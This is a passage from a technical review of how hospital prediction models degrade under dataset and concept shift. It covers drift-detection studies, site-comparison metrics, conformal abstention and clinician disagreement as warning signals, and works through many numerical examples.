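In the second year, 240 of the 900 patients had high scores, so h is 26.7% and π is 11.1%. That is 100 cases, the number that occurred.

Covariate shift could produce the same 240 high scores. The predicted risks of 50% and 6% would then still be correct, and about 160 patients would have the outcome. The same scores can therefore come from an accurate model or from one that predicts 60% too many cases. The hospital needs outcomes, or outside knowledge of what changed, to tell which it has.

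Tests on inputs cannot detect a pure concept shift, because it leaves the mix of patients, P(x), unchanged. After the shift, they raise alarms only at their usual false-alarm rate. Tests on the model's scores cannot detect it either, because each score is a fixed function of x. Using more patients or a more sensitive test would not help.

Noori and colleagues analysed 2.9 million predictions from a model of missed appointments at Mount Sinai in New York. During severe weather, the rate of missed appointments was 5.5 percentage points higher on average, and the model's AUROC fell by as much as 0.084 from about 0.65. If the patients and bookings were much the same as on other days and the model's inputs did not include the weather, no test of those inputs could have detected the problem.

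Many real concept shifts also change the inputs. COVID-19 weakened the link between fever and bacterial sepsis and also brought many more feverish patients into hospital. Wider use of statins would be harder to detect from the inputs of a model that does not include statin use. A lack of input alarms is therefore weak evidence that a model still works, especially after a change in treatment.

### Seven Toronto hospitals

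*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of these methods on hospital records. It covers 143,049 patients on general internal medicine wards between January 2010 and August 2020. The researchers trained a neural network to predict, once a day, whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks, using 91 predictors from laboratory tests, transfusions, imaging reports and administrative records. The study was retrospective, but it imitated live use by training the main model on data from 2010–2018 and testing it on data from 2019–2020.

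The researchers compared several detectors on artificial shifts and chose MMD applied to the model's scores. They used it to compare groups of patients, hospitals and periods. To find when a change occurred, they ran it on a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time.

| Comparison | Did the detector find a shift? |
|---|---|
| Men and women | No |
| Age groups under 65 | Yes, larger for younger patients |
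| Patients from nursing homes or acute care institutions | Yes |
| Model from academic hospitals, used at community hospitals | No |
| Model from community hospitals, used at academic hospitals | Yes |
| New high-sensitivity troponin test at two hospitals | No |
| Fewer BNP or D-dimer tests at one hospital | Yes |
| COVID-19 pandemic | Not overall, but yes in April 2020 |

BNP is a hormone that rises in heart failure, and D-dimer is a protein fragment that rises when the body breaks down blood clots. The shifts in these tests date from 2015 and 2018, but the paper is inconsistent about which came first. Both are local practice drift, because one hospital ordered the tests less often. The negative result for troponin may mean that the new test hardly affected the predictions. Troponin values could still have changed, because the detector used only scores.

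Subasri and colleagues report that the shifts they identified reduced the AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve, or both. The area under the precision-recall curve is higher when a model finds more of the patients who die and raises fewer false alarms. The effects varied by patient group. When a model from community hospitals moved to academic ones, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. For younger patients, the AUROC rose by 0.07 but the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.26. Both changes in test orders lowered the AUROC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The BNP shift lowered it by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system, and the D-dimer shift lowered it by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases and 0.11 for those with cancers.

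The largest of these figures may be unreliable, because with so many diagnostic groups, some will show a large fall by chance. It is also not obvious why a heart-failure test should matter most for neurological patients. The paper's error margins reflect only variation between five random starting points for the network, not chance differences between patients, so they understate the uncertainty for small groups.

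Retraining on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals, while pretraining only on community hospitals raised it by 0.05 at those hospitals. However, fine-tuning on increasing amounts of community data made the model worse at academic hospitals.

Over time, updating the model after a detected shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. The best results came from updating every 120 days on the previous 60 days of data, with 1,000 hospital stays per test and an alarm threshold of p = 0.01. The researchers appear to have chosen these settings and measured the benefit on the same 18 months of data, which would overstate the benefit in later use.

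The paper reports an AUROC gain of 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic, which is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model's would have been at most 0.56, close to chance, in a period with no overall shift. The figure is probably a misprint, perhaps for 0.04, which would match the other gains.

Because the detector doesn't need outcomes, a hospital that detects a shift early can warn clinicians or switch the model off at once. It can't retrain the model until enough outcomes are available.

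### Chest X-rays during COVID-19

In the Toronto study, the shifts the researchers examined came with some loss of performance. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear shift with no loss of performance. The researchers used 239,235 chest X-rays from Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A classifier looked for 14 abnormalities, and the researchers took the correct answers from the imaging reports.

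They applied MMD to the classifier's outputs, to a compressed version of each image produced by a second neural network, and to both together. The combined test detected the start and end of the first COVID-19 wave, though with a delay. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the 14 abnormalities, barely changed.

The classifier may still have worked, making the alarm harmless, or the average may have hidden a problem. When the researchers artificially changed the share of patients from each hospital site, the average performance measures changed by less than 3%, while results for single abnormalities varied more. Performance on a fixed list of abnormalities also cannot show how a classifier handles a disease that is not on the list. Kore and colleagues therefore see an alarm as a reason to re-evaluate a model rather than as proof that it has failed. Using alarms this way is particularly helpful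 when experts must label images by hand, because the hospital can pay for labelling only when something has changed.

The tests were much more sensitive to some changes than to others. With 4,000 images in each group, the combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected increases in inpatients or patients aged 65 or older only when they reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. A 40% increase in male patients was significant with 4,000 images, but none of the increases they tried was significant with 500. A small clinic could take months to collect 4,000 X-rays, which would remove much of the advantage over waiting for outcomes.

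### Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

Most of the ways in which a model's inputs can change do not affect its output. A logistic regression with ten predictors combines them into one weighted sum, so patients' values can move in nine independent directions without altering the score. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, used this property to trigger alarms with changes that were certain not to affect the model's output. They changed the internal image data of two chest X-ray classifiers in directions that left all 18 outputs the same to 13 decimal places. Monitoring the internal data raised an alarm in all six trials, while monitoring the outputs raised none.

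They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them. Monitoring the internal data raised an alarm in 97% of cases, compared with 52% for monitoring the outputs. The average change in predicted probability was the best guide to the rise in the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predictions and outcomes. Measures of change in the internal data were no better a guide than assuming the same average rise every time.

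This favours monitoring outputs, but not exclusively, because MMD on the internal data was the best guide to losses in AUROC. Badea and colleagues conclude that a hospital must specify which kind of harm it wants to detect. Their results come from artificial alterations, and neither classifier met the study's minimum AUROC of 0.75 on the images. The ranking of methods may therefore not hold for a good model in a real hospital.

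Output monitoring can also mislead, because a model may become more confident as it fails. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied eight models of supply-chain decisions through COVID-19. Each model gave a set of possible answers that should have contained the right one 90% of the time. After the shift, the share of sets containing the right answer fell by 0.1 percentage points for the most robust model and by 77 for the worst. Maximum mean discrepancy, a classifier test and the population stability index flagged all eight models. This is unsurprising for the stability index, since Lee counted any value above 0.002 as a shift instead of the conventional 0.1. The size of the signal was almost unrelated to how far the share fell.

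In the models that failed worst, the sets of possible answers became smaller even as they stopped containing the right one. A monitor that took this greater confidence as a sign of accuracy would have shown an improvement. The best warning sign was heavy dependence on a single predictor, which had a rank correlation of 0.85 with how badly the models failed across 16 tasks from several fields. This sign was much weaker for random forests and neural networks than for the study's main type of model. Two of the worst models relied mainly on a document number, which a careful developer would have excluded.

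An intensive-care model in Bern, Switzerland, shows a similar problem in patients. Among patients whose circulation would fail within eight hours, Noori and colleagues found that the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the last lactate test was under 2 hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. If staff began to order lactate tests less often, average scores could fall, and a hospital might wrongly conclude that its patients had become healthier.

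A more direct way to estimate harm is to reproduce the shift on past patients whose outcomes are known. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show that this works only if the analyst knows whether the population changed or only the way its data reached the model. For a population change, the analyst gives each past patient with characteristics a the weight

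w(a) = P_now(a) / P_ref(a)

so that patients of a kind that has become twice as common count double. For a recording fault, the analyst applies the same fault to the past records, for example by deleting as many ages as are now missing, and leaves the outcomes alone.

In the order-set example, an analyst who chooses wrongly will miss the fault. Suppose the hospital treats the rise in lactate orders from 10% to 80% as a change in its patients and gives more weight to past patients with an order. Those patients had a 6.9% risk of sepsis, so the hospital calculates 59 cases per 1,000 patients, which matches the model's prediction, and concludes that nothing is wrong. If it instead marks 700 of the 900 past patients without an order as having one, the model again predicts 59 cases, but the records show only 23. The AUROC falls to 0.52, and the hospital discovers the fault without waiting for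 new outcomes. To choose correctly, it has to know that the orders came from the order set and not from doctors' suspicions.

Leest and colleagues combined the two methods and tested them on public datasets with simulated faults. On 12 benchmark datasets with missing data, the average error in the estimated AUROC was 0.019, compared with 0.030 when they assumed that performance had not changed. They also simulated twelve weeks of monitoring for a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. In week 6, a wrong payment code did the most damage. Another fault had removed the profile data for many customers that week, but repairing it would have gained little. A hospital with several alarms could use such estimates to decide which to address first.

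In week 8, the model's performance dropped sharply and the method did not detect it. The share of customers who left had nearly doubled since the week before, and the researchers could not establish why. A concept shift could have this effect, because reproducing the changes in the inputs would not reproduce a change in the risk itself. The outcomes that revealed the drop were not available for 37 days.

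## Measuring whether a hospital or a patient is atypical

An analyst can compare a hospital with its own past, with other hospitals, or with a model's development data. A hospital may be unusual for its region yet closely resemble the hospital that supplied the development data. The model may then suit it better than it suits its neighbours.

### Distances between hospitals

*Stability metrics for multi-source biomedical data based on simplicial projections* (Sáez, Robles and García-Gómez, 2014) compares any number of sites without choosing one as the standard. If hospitals A, B and C gave a drug to 20%, 22% and 60% of similar patients, C would stand out. The method does not adjust for differences between patients, so C would also stand out if it gave the drug more often only because its patients were sicker.

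The analyst first estimates how the data are distributed at each site. Here the distribution is the share of patients with and without the drug. For a continuous measurement such as age, Sáez and colleagues fit a smooth curve, and for many variables at once they compress the data into a few dimensions.

The next step is to calculate the Jensen–Shannon distance between each pair of sites:

d(P, Q) = √[½ Σ P(i) log₂(P(i) / M(i)) + ½ Σ Q(i) log₂(Q(i) / M(i))]

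P(i) and Q(i) are the shares of the two hospitals' patients in category i, and M(i) is the average of the two shares. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For A and C, the average distribution is 40% with the drug and 60% without. The two sums are 0.132 and 0.117, their average is 0.125, and the distance is the square root of that, 0.35. The distance is 0.33 between B and C and 0.02 between A and B.

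The analyst then represents each hospital as a point, with these distances between the points. Three hospitals form a triangle, four form a tetrahedron, and larger numbers form the equivalent figure in more dimensions, called a simplex. A, B and C form a long, thin triangle with C alone at one end. The centre of the figure is the average position of its points and represents typical practice, though no hospital has to follow it.

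The global deviation is the average distance from the sites to this centre, divided by the value that average would have if every pair of sites were 1 apart (0.577 for three sites). The outlyingness of one site is its own distance from the centre, divided by the largest distance possible (1 − 1/n for n sites).

| Hospital | Patients given the drug | Distance from the centre | Outlyingness |
|---|---|---|---|
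| A | 20% | 0.124 | 0.19 |
| B | 22% | 0.104 | 0.16 |
| C | 60% | 0.229 | 0.34 |

The average distance is 0.152, so the global deviation is 0.26. Sáez and colleagues liken this measure to a standard deviation, although their formula averages the distances rather than their squares.

A and B almost agree, but their scores are surprisingly high because C shifts the centre towards itself. This effect is smaller in a larger group. With nine hospitals at 20% and one at 60%, the outlier would score 0.35 and each of the others 0.04. In a small group, the distances between pairs of hospitals are therefore worth checking as well.

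An analyst can compare a hospital with a model's development data by calculating the distance between them directly, which doesn't require the centre. If the development hospital gave the drug to 60% of its patients, A and B would be the atypical settings for that model.

### Recording faults and small sites

Sáez and colleagues tested the method on 738 patients examined for heart disease at four centres. The last four columns give each centre's outlyingness.

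| Variable | Global deviation | Cleveland | Budapest | Zurich | Long Beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting blood pressure | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Age | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Cholesterol | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Eleven variables together | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The differences in age were real, since Budapest had younger patients and Long Beach older ones. Zurich's cholesterol score of 0.97 probably came from a recording error. Missing values should have been entered as −9, but Zurich seems to have entered them as 0. A model that used those zeros as measurements would have treated the patients as having no cholesterol. Zurich barely stood out when Sáez and colleagues combined all eleven variables, so a hospital that checked only the combined score could have missed the error.

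The method gives no p-value or confidence interval, which is a serious gap for small hospitals. If two hospitals with 50 patients each both give the drug to 20% of patients in the long run, they would still appear about 0.07 apart on average by chance. That is more than three times the distance between A and B. Each hospital would need nearly 600 patients to bring this average distance down to 0.02.

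Tiikkainen, Collin and Koneswarakantha (2026), in *Enhancing Data Quality in Clinical Trials*, compared three methods of flagging unusual sites that differ in how they treat small sites. They took data from 15 completed drug trials and shuffled patients between sites to remove any real differences. They then altered blood pressure, weight or laboratory values at three randomly chosen sites and checked which sites each method flagged.

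| Method | Altered sites found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Flag sites whose average lies far outside the usual range | Most | Many |
| Compare each site with all the others by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Fewest | Almost none |
| Mixed-effects model | More than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Very few |

The first method ignores the number of patients, so it can flag a very small site because of one extreme patient. A mixed-effects model assumes that sites vary around a common average and moves each site's estimate towards that average, with larger moves for sites with fewer patients. Suppose hospitals' true rates of prescribing a drug vary around 30% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and one hospital gives the drug to 60% of its patients. The model would estimate that hospital's true rate at about 40% if it had 10 patients and about 57% if it had 200.

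Tiikkainen and colleagues work for drug companies that helped develop the software they tested. Trial sites all follow one protocol, whereas ordinary hospitals differ for many legitimate reasons, and the shuffling removed such differences from the test. The same methods would flag far more ordinary hospitals, and most of those flags would be statistically correct without indicating an error.

### Months in place of hospitals

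The same geometry works within one hospital, with months in place of sites. Pérez-Benito, Sáez and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal variability analysis reveals biases in electronic health records*, applied it to 108,347 admissions at Hospital La Fe in Valencia, Spain, between 2010 and 2016. They compared each month with a reference month. When the distance between them grew too large, they recorded a change and made the new month the reference. They then asked the hospital's managers what had happened.

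| Reorganisation | Change in the records |
|---|---|
| Move to new buildings, December 2010 to February 2011 | Distance of 0.74 between December and January; fewer operations and more urgent admissions |
| Merger of services from four centres, early 2011 | Distance of 0.73 between February and March; different services recorded at admission and discharge |
| Follow-up of chronic patients at the old site, 2013 to mid-2016 | New pattern of discharge destinations in 2013, and another change in 2016 |
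| Admission on the day of surgery from 2014, and 80,000 more residents to serve from 2015 | More one-night stays; yearly admissions up from 14,295 in 2014 to 18,063 in 2015 |

Some of these changes would affect a prediction model. The share of operations done on the day of admission rose from 0% to 75%, so a model that relied on measurements from the night before surgery would have lacked those measurements for most surgical patients.

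The match between reorganisations and changes is convincing for the move, but less so for the rest, because Pérez-Benito and colleagues looked for explanations after seeing the changes, and a large hospital reorganises something most years. They first counted the last row as two findings, then merged them on the advice of the hospital's experts. The hospital also replaced its information system during the move, so the distance of 0.74 reflects a change in patients and possibly also a change in how data were recorded.

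Some changes remain unexplained. *EHRtemporalVariability* (Sáez, Gutiérrez-Sacristán and colleagues, 2020) describes free software for the method and reports an abrupt change in October 1998 in the diagnosis codes of 12,000 patients with autism at Boston Children's Hospital. The change coincided with a yearly update of the codes, but the documented update did not explain it.

Rockenschaub, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Data-driven discovery of changes in clinical code usage over time*, looked for coding changes across England. In hospital records, the mix of cardiovascular codes drifted slowly until 2008, then jumped in the spring of 2010, 2012 and 2014. Between March and April 2012, acute heart attacks rose from 8.0% to 10.9% of the cardiovascular codes, while repeat heart attacks fell from 1.4% to 0.5%. Patients' age, sex and social background hardly changed. The jumps coincided with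 new coding guidance, which Rockenschaub and colleagues consider the likely cause.

That is plausible, but moving cases from the repeat code to the acute one can explain at most 0.9 of the 2.9 percentage points, so the guidance must have affected other codes too. After the jump, a model that predicts the acute code would suddenly appear to underestimate risk.

In pooled data, a change in which sites contribute can look like a change in patients. In general practice records from the same years, for example, patients' social background began to shift in 2011, probably mainly because practices were leaving the database. The number of contributing practices fell from 343 to 165 by the end of 2015.

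Distances from different papers are not always comparable. Rockenschaub and colleagues report an average change of 0.0015 a month and equate it to a rise in one disease from 1% to 2.2% of patients. The formula above gives 0.0017 for that rise before taking the square root and 0.04 after, so they seem to have left out the root.

### Predicting which hospital a patient came from

Another way to compare two sites is to build a model that predicts which site each patient came from. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) proposed this in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies of clinical prediction models*. They pool the development data with data from the new hospital and fit a logistic regression, called a membership model, whose inputs include both the predictors and the outcome of the original model. The method resembles the classifier that separates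 earlier patients from later ones, except that it separates patients by site instead of by period.

The AUROC of the membership model measures how different the sites are. With drug use as the only input, the AUROC would be 0.51 for hospitals A and B, barely better than guessing, and 0.70 for A and C.

Debray and colleagues use the membership model to interpret tests of a prediction model at a new site. If the membership model cannot distinguish the two sites' patients, good performance at the new site shows only that the original result can be reproduced in similar patients. If it can distinguish them, good performance is evidence that the prediction model also works in different patients. Poor performance can also reflect the mix of patients, because patients who are more alike are harder to rank by risk. In a study of 104 cardiovascular models, the median AUROC was 0.76 in the development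 data and 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for the mix of patients raised the second figure to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike.

Like a classifier that compares periods, a membership model can pick up irrelevant differences. It also doesn't separate differences in patients from differences in practice, so a high AUROC may mean that C has different patients or that it treats similar patients differently.

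### Predicting which treatment a patient would have received

To isolate differences in practice, an analyst can train a model on a reference centre's records to predict which patients receive a treatment there. The analyst then applies the model to another hospital's patients to estimate how many of them the reference centre would have treated. If the estimate is 25 out of 100 and the hospital treated 45, the hospital gave the treatment 1.8 times as often as the reference centre would have, after allowing for the recorded differences between patients.

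Schwartz and Georgiadis (2025), in *Evidence Based Gait Analysis Interpretation Tools (EB-GAIT)*, built such models at Gillette Children's, a hospital in Minnesota that assesses how patients walk and recommends surgery. They used 7,546 assessments of 2,090 patients, most of them children with cerebral palsy, and made one model for each of 12 common operations. On patients left out of the training data, the AUROCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, so the centre's unwritten habits were fairly predictable.

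Anyone using these models to compare centres would first have to correct their probabilities. Schwartz and Georgiadis trained each model on equal numbers of treated and untreated legs, although surgeons performed adductor release, one of the operations, on only 334 of the 7,546 legs. For that operation, an uncorrected output of 50% corresponds to a real frequency of about 4%. Only about one in nine legs with an output above the 50% threshold would have had the operation.

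Schwartz and Georgiadis compared Gillette with its own history, not with other centres. For every operation performed, they calculated a score from the model's probability p:

score = (2p − 1)², with a minus sign if p is below 0.5

An operation with a probability of 90% scores 0.64, and one with a probability of 20% scores −0.36. The total over all 12 operations measures how closely a patient's surgery followed the centre's usual practice. An operation that did not take place scores zero, so the total can identify unusual surgery but not an unusual decision not to operate.

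Patients whose surgery followed usual practice did better. An overall measure of walking improved by about 10 points in patients with a total of 4 and did not improve in patients with a total of −2. Part of that difference may be unrelated to following usual practice. Each operation scores at most 1, so a total of 4 requires at least four operations, and patients who need that many have more room to improve.

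### When unusual practice is better

Usual practice at Gillette was sometimes poor. Surgeons there often cut and rotated the thigh bone when an examination showed it was twisted, even if the child's feet pointed in a normal direction during walking. Schwartz and Georgiadis had found in earlier work that these children did badly, so a surgeon who declined to operate on them would have been right, even though the decision was atypical.

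They therefore pair each treatment model with a second model that predicts the result. In a simulation, surgeons rotated the thigh bone only if usual practice favoured it and the predicted improvement exceeded 7.5 points. The share of legs operated on fell from 26% to 15%, and the average predicted improvement among them rose from 6 to 12 points. Choosing only patients with large predicted gains necessarily raises the predicted average, so the simulation cannot show that real patients would benefit as much.

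The same question applies to hospital C. Suppose that patients have a 20% risk of a heart attack without the drug and 10% with it. The rate is then 18% at A and 14% at C. A model developed at A that does not include the drug would predict 18% at C, overestimating risk there by more than a quarter. C would be the most atypical of the three hospitals, and the model would be worst calibrated there. But because C's patients would also fare best, the hospital should correct the model and keep prescribing the drug.

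Unusual practice is better if comparable patients have better outcomes under it, which measures of distance don't capture. Trials of the treatment are the best evidence. Without them, a hospital can compare its outcomes with those of similar patients elsewhere, but it must allow for differences that neither hospital recorded. A clinician who senses that local practice is atypical needs the same evidence to judge whether it is better.

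### Local validation and silent running

If hospitals differ this much, a model's good result at one is weak evidence that it will perform well at another. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that testing can never fully validate a model, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time.

Patients and recorded data can differ greatly between hospitals and clinicians. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. In another, the recorded share of patients on hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% depending on which clinician had asked. Some clinicians had asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

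A model that detected hip fractures on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, pain and similar traits, and to 0.52 when they also matched patients on scanner type and the urgency of the request. The model seems to have relied largely on how the hospital handled patients with suspected fractures, which may differ at another hospital.

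Researchers tested a model that predicts death from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, 0.65 deaths occurred for every one predicted. For a new hospital, the 95% prediction interval for this ratio was 0.23 to 1.89. Correcting every prediction for the average error would still leave a range of about 0.35 to 2.9, so no single correction could make the model safe for all hospitals.

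One could object that no empirical claim is ever settled for good, and that a model with good results in dozens of varied hospitals deserves some trust. Van Calster and colleagues accept that such results would be reassuring, though not a guarantee. Their argument depends on how much results vary, so it would matter much less for a model whose results hardly varied. They advise testing a model locally before using it and monitoring it afterwards.

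A hospital can do the local test on old records, but running the model silently is more realistic. In a silent run, the model scores current patients and stores the results without showing them to clinicians. This shows whether each predictor reaches the model in time. Old records can hide delays because staff may have entered or corrected values later. Since clinicians do not see the scores, treatment prompted by alerts cannot distort the outcomes.

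Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that such a test needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the outcome, or without it if that is rarer. A hospital that scores 500 patients a month would need two to four months for an outcome that affects 10% of them, and 20 to 40 months for one that affects 1%. With 100 expected cases, chance alone can still move the observed-to-expected ratio by about 20% in either direction. The test would detect an error as large as the COVID-19 model's average error, but could easily miss a ratio of 0.9.

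During silent running, as when alerts are withheld, patients may miss warnings that would have helped them. To repeat silent running after a reorganisation, the hospital would have to switch off alerts that its staff have come to rely on.

### Hospitals unlike the source

A hospital with no outcome data of its own can try to estimate how well a model will work there. Ulichney and Coston (2026) did this in *Beyond the Training Distribution* using eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions at US hospitals. They trained models at hospital 208, whose patients were close to the database average, and estimated the models' errors at three hospitals with different patients: one with younger patients and more African Americans, one with more white patients, and one with older patients and more whose ethnicity was unknown or "other".

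The method begins with a membership model. If g(x) is the probability that a patient with characteristics x comes from the new hospital, each source patient gets the weight

w(x) = [g(x) / (1 − g(x))] × [source patients / new patients]

Suppose a model's average error is 0.10 for younger patients and 0.25 for older ones, and older patients make up 20% of the source hospital and 40% of the new one. To match the new hospital's age mix, each older source patient gets a weight of 2 and each younger one a weight of 0.75. This raises the expected error from 0.13 to 0.16.

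The study's outcomes were laboratory test results, such as troponin, which were available only for patients whose doctors had ordered the test. Ulichney and Coston therefore also give more weight to tested patients of a kind that doctors seldom test. They add a model of the expected error for each kind of patient, which makes the estimate less sensitive to mistakes in the weights.

When outcomes were simulated for real patients, so that the true error was known, this method had the least bias at all three dissimilar hospitals. Its typical error was among the lowest, but at some hospitals a simpler method did about as well. With real outcomes, it estimated that a model of raised BNP had clearly larger errors at two of the hospitals than the source hospital's results suggested. The true errors there are unknown, so this part of the study shows only that the choice of method affects the estimate.

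The method also assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk at both hospitals. A difference in treatment breaks that assumption, so the estimate for hospital C, where the drug lowers patients' risk, would be wrong however many patients the analyst had. When Ulichney and Coston simulated such differences, every method they tried became more biased as the differences grew. The approach therefore suits hospitals with unusual patients, but it can't replace local outcome data where practice is unusual.

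### Single patients

Even a typical hospital has patients unlike any in the development data, and most models give them a score anyway. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a neural network for sepsis that first compares the patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the patient fits neither group, COMPOSER reports the case as indeterminate and withholds the score.

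The check uses conformal prediction, a method that ranks a new case among known ones by how unusual it is. In its basic form,

p = (1 + number of stored patients at least as unusual) / (1 + number of stored patients)

If 9 of 999 stored patients are at least as unusual as the new one, p is 0.01. A model that withholds its score when p is below 0.05 would not score this patient. It would also withhold scores from about 5% of patients who come from the same population as the stored ones.

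Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on intensive-care and emergency patients from two US health systems. Of more than six million predictions, it withheld roughly 20% of those for patients without sepsis and 8% of those for patients with it. Withholding therefore removed a larger share of potential false alarms than of potential true ones. But some patients with sepsis went without a score for part of their stay, and staff must not mistake a missing score for a low one. Comparisons with other models must also include the withheld cases, since any model looks better if it can skip the difficult ones.

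*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports on 6,217 patients with sepsis treated before or after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced COMPOSER's alerts. In-hospital mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected without the alerts. The study did not compare COMPOSER with a version that scored every patient, so it cannot show whether withholding scores contributed to the result.

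The share of withheld scores could also be an early sign of drift. If it rose from 20% to 35% after a laboratory changed its equipment, the hospital would know within days that the model was receiving unfamiliar data. However, the check uses only the data in the record. A feverish patient in April 2020 could have had a temperature, pulse and blood count well within the range of earlier sepsis patients, and the model would have given them a score as usual.

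## Clinicians' disagreement with the model as a warning sign

A doctor treating that feverish patient in April 2020 would have known about the new virus, even if the temperature, pulse and blood count looked familiar. Clinicians often learn of a change before it shows in the data. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* recommends that they use this knowledge by noting when a prediction conflicts with their judgement and by often considering whether their practice is atypical or has recently changed.

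### What the letter asks of clinicians

The clinician forms a judgement, compares it with the model's output, considers whether local practice could explain any mismatch, and reports the mismatch. The letter does not define a mismatch, and a predicted risk of 7% is hard to compare with a feeling that a patient looks unwell. The simplest solution is to compare whether the clinician would have treated the patient for sepsis with whether the alert fired.

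Clinicians don't need statistics to ask about their own practice. In the supplement, Finlayson and colleagues cite a melanoma-detection program whose specificity differed by up to 40% depending on whether someone had drawn on the skin with a surgical marker. A dermatologist knows whether the clinic marks lesions before photographing them. They also cite a model of rheumatoid arthritis whose AUROC fell from 0.91 at a university hospital to 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients. Doctors at the second hospital could have guessed that their patients were different. Habits are harder to recognise when everyone nearby shares them, so a doctor who has worked at only one hospital may need the comparisons in the previous section.

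The letter also lists changes that staff should report, including new documentation templates that the IT department may have missed, patients from groups the service rarely sees, and outputs that seem less sensible in outpatient clinics than on the wards. Staff can make some of these reports before the first wrong prediction. Staff at Clalit's laboratories presumably knew about the new LDH test kit in March 2023, months before the monitoring system flagged its effect.

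In return, the hospital's AI governance team must make reporting easy. It must also tell the clinician that it has noted the concern and, where appropriate, what it has done about it.

The letter's example of a mismatch is Michigan's sepsis alert, but the nurses there had reported a rise in the number of alerts rather than disagreement about individual patients. Staff readily notice too many alerts but are less likely to notice a missing one, because nothing prompts them to compare their judgement with a low score.

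### From one disagreement to 400 outputs

A single disagreement is weak evidence of drift. Suppose clinicians disagree with 10% of outputs from a sound model and 15% from a drifted one, and the hospital thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has drifted. By Bayes' rule, one disagreement raises that chance to

(0.05 × 0.15) / (0.05 × 0.15 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 7.3%

Disagreements become informative when a hospital counts them. If clinicians disagree with 10% of a sound model's outputs, 400 outputs would produce 40 disagreements on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6. A count of 60 is 3.3 standard deviations above that average, which would happen by chance in roughly one in a thousand batches of 400. It would raise the probability of drift from 5% to about 88%.

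The signal depends on clinicians' willingness to disagree with the model. Suppose they defer to the drifted model in four out of five of the additional cases, and disagreement rises only to 11%. The expected number of disagreements is then 44, well within the usual variation. The table uses the earlier sample-size formula, with an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level.

| Rate of recorded disagreement | Outputs needed | Time at 500 outputs a month |
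|---|---|---|
| 10% → 15% | 320 | 19 days |
| 10% → 11%, because clinicians defer | 7,200 | 14 months |
| 2% → 3%, because they record only one disagreement in five | 1,750 | 3.5 months |

Clinicians' disagreement with the model can reveal drift sooner than outcomes that take months to arrive, but only if clinicians don't defer to the model.

The calculation treats each output as a separate piece of evidence, which is wrong for models that score the same patient repeatedly. If the 400 outputs came from 40 patients with ten each, and the clinician either agreed or disagreed with all ten for a given patient, the standard deviation would be 19 instead of 6, and a count of 60 would mean little. The hospital should count each patient once or use a method that allows for repeated scores.

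A rise in disagreement also doesn't show whether the model's performance or the clinicians' behavior has changed. New staff or a new guideline could produce the same 60 disagreements even if the model is sound. A steady rate isn't reassuring either if the model was a poor fit from the start.

### What makes a judgement independent

Comparing clinicians' judgement with the model's output works best if clinicians form their judgement before they see the score. Someone who has just read a score of 80 may find reasons to worry about the patient, an effect measured in experiments on reliance on AI. Few hospitals could ask for a written judgement before every score, but a sample would be enough. If 20 doctors each recorded one estimate per working day for a randomly chosen patient before opening the score, the hospital would have 400 comparisons in four weeks. The sample would also include patients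 whose scores are too low to trigger an alert and prompt a comparison.

The clinician's judgement must also rest on different information from the model's. If a laboratory reports a wrong value, a doctor who relies on it will make the same mistake as the model, and the two will agree. The high-sensitivity troponin test is a realistic example, because Finlayson and colleagues cite work on doctors' own difficulties in adapting to it. A doctor unaware of the new test could read a slightly raised result as a heart attack, just as an old model would. The doctor's observations at the bedside are therefore more useful for the comparison than a second reading of the same chart.

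Finally, clinicians' judgement must not have drifted with local practice. If surgeons gradually began to operate on milder cases, a model with fixed weights would keep recommending the old threshold, and the surgeons might report it as faulty even though it was their own practice that had changed. The letter's question about one's own practice guards against this mistake. But if the hospital had retuned the model on its recent records, the model's recommendations would match the surgeons' decisions, and only a comparison with other hospitals or with patients' outcomes could reveal the change.

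### Disagreement when the model is right

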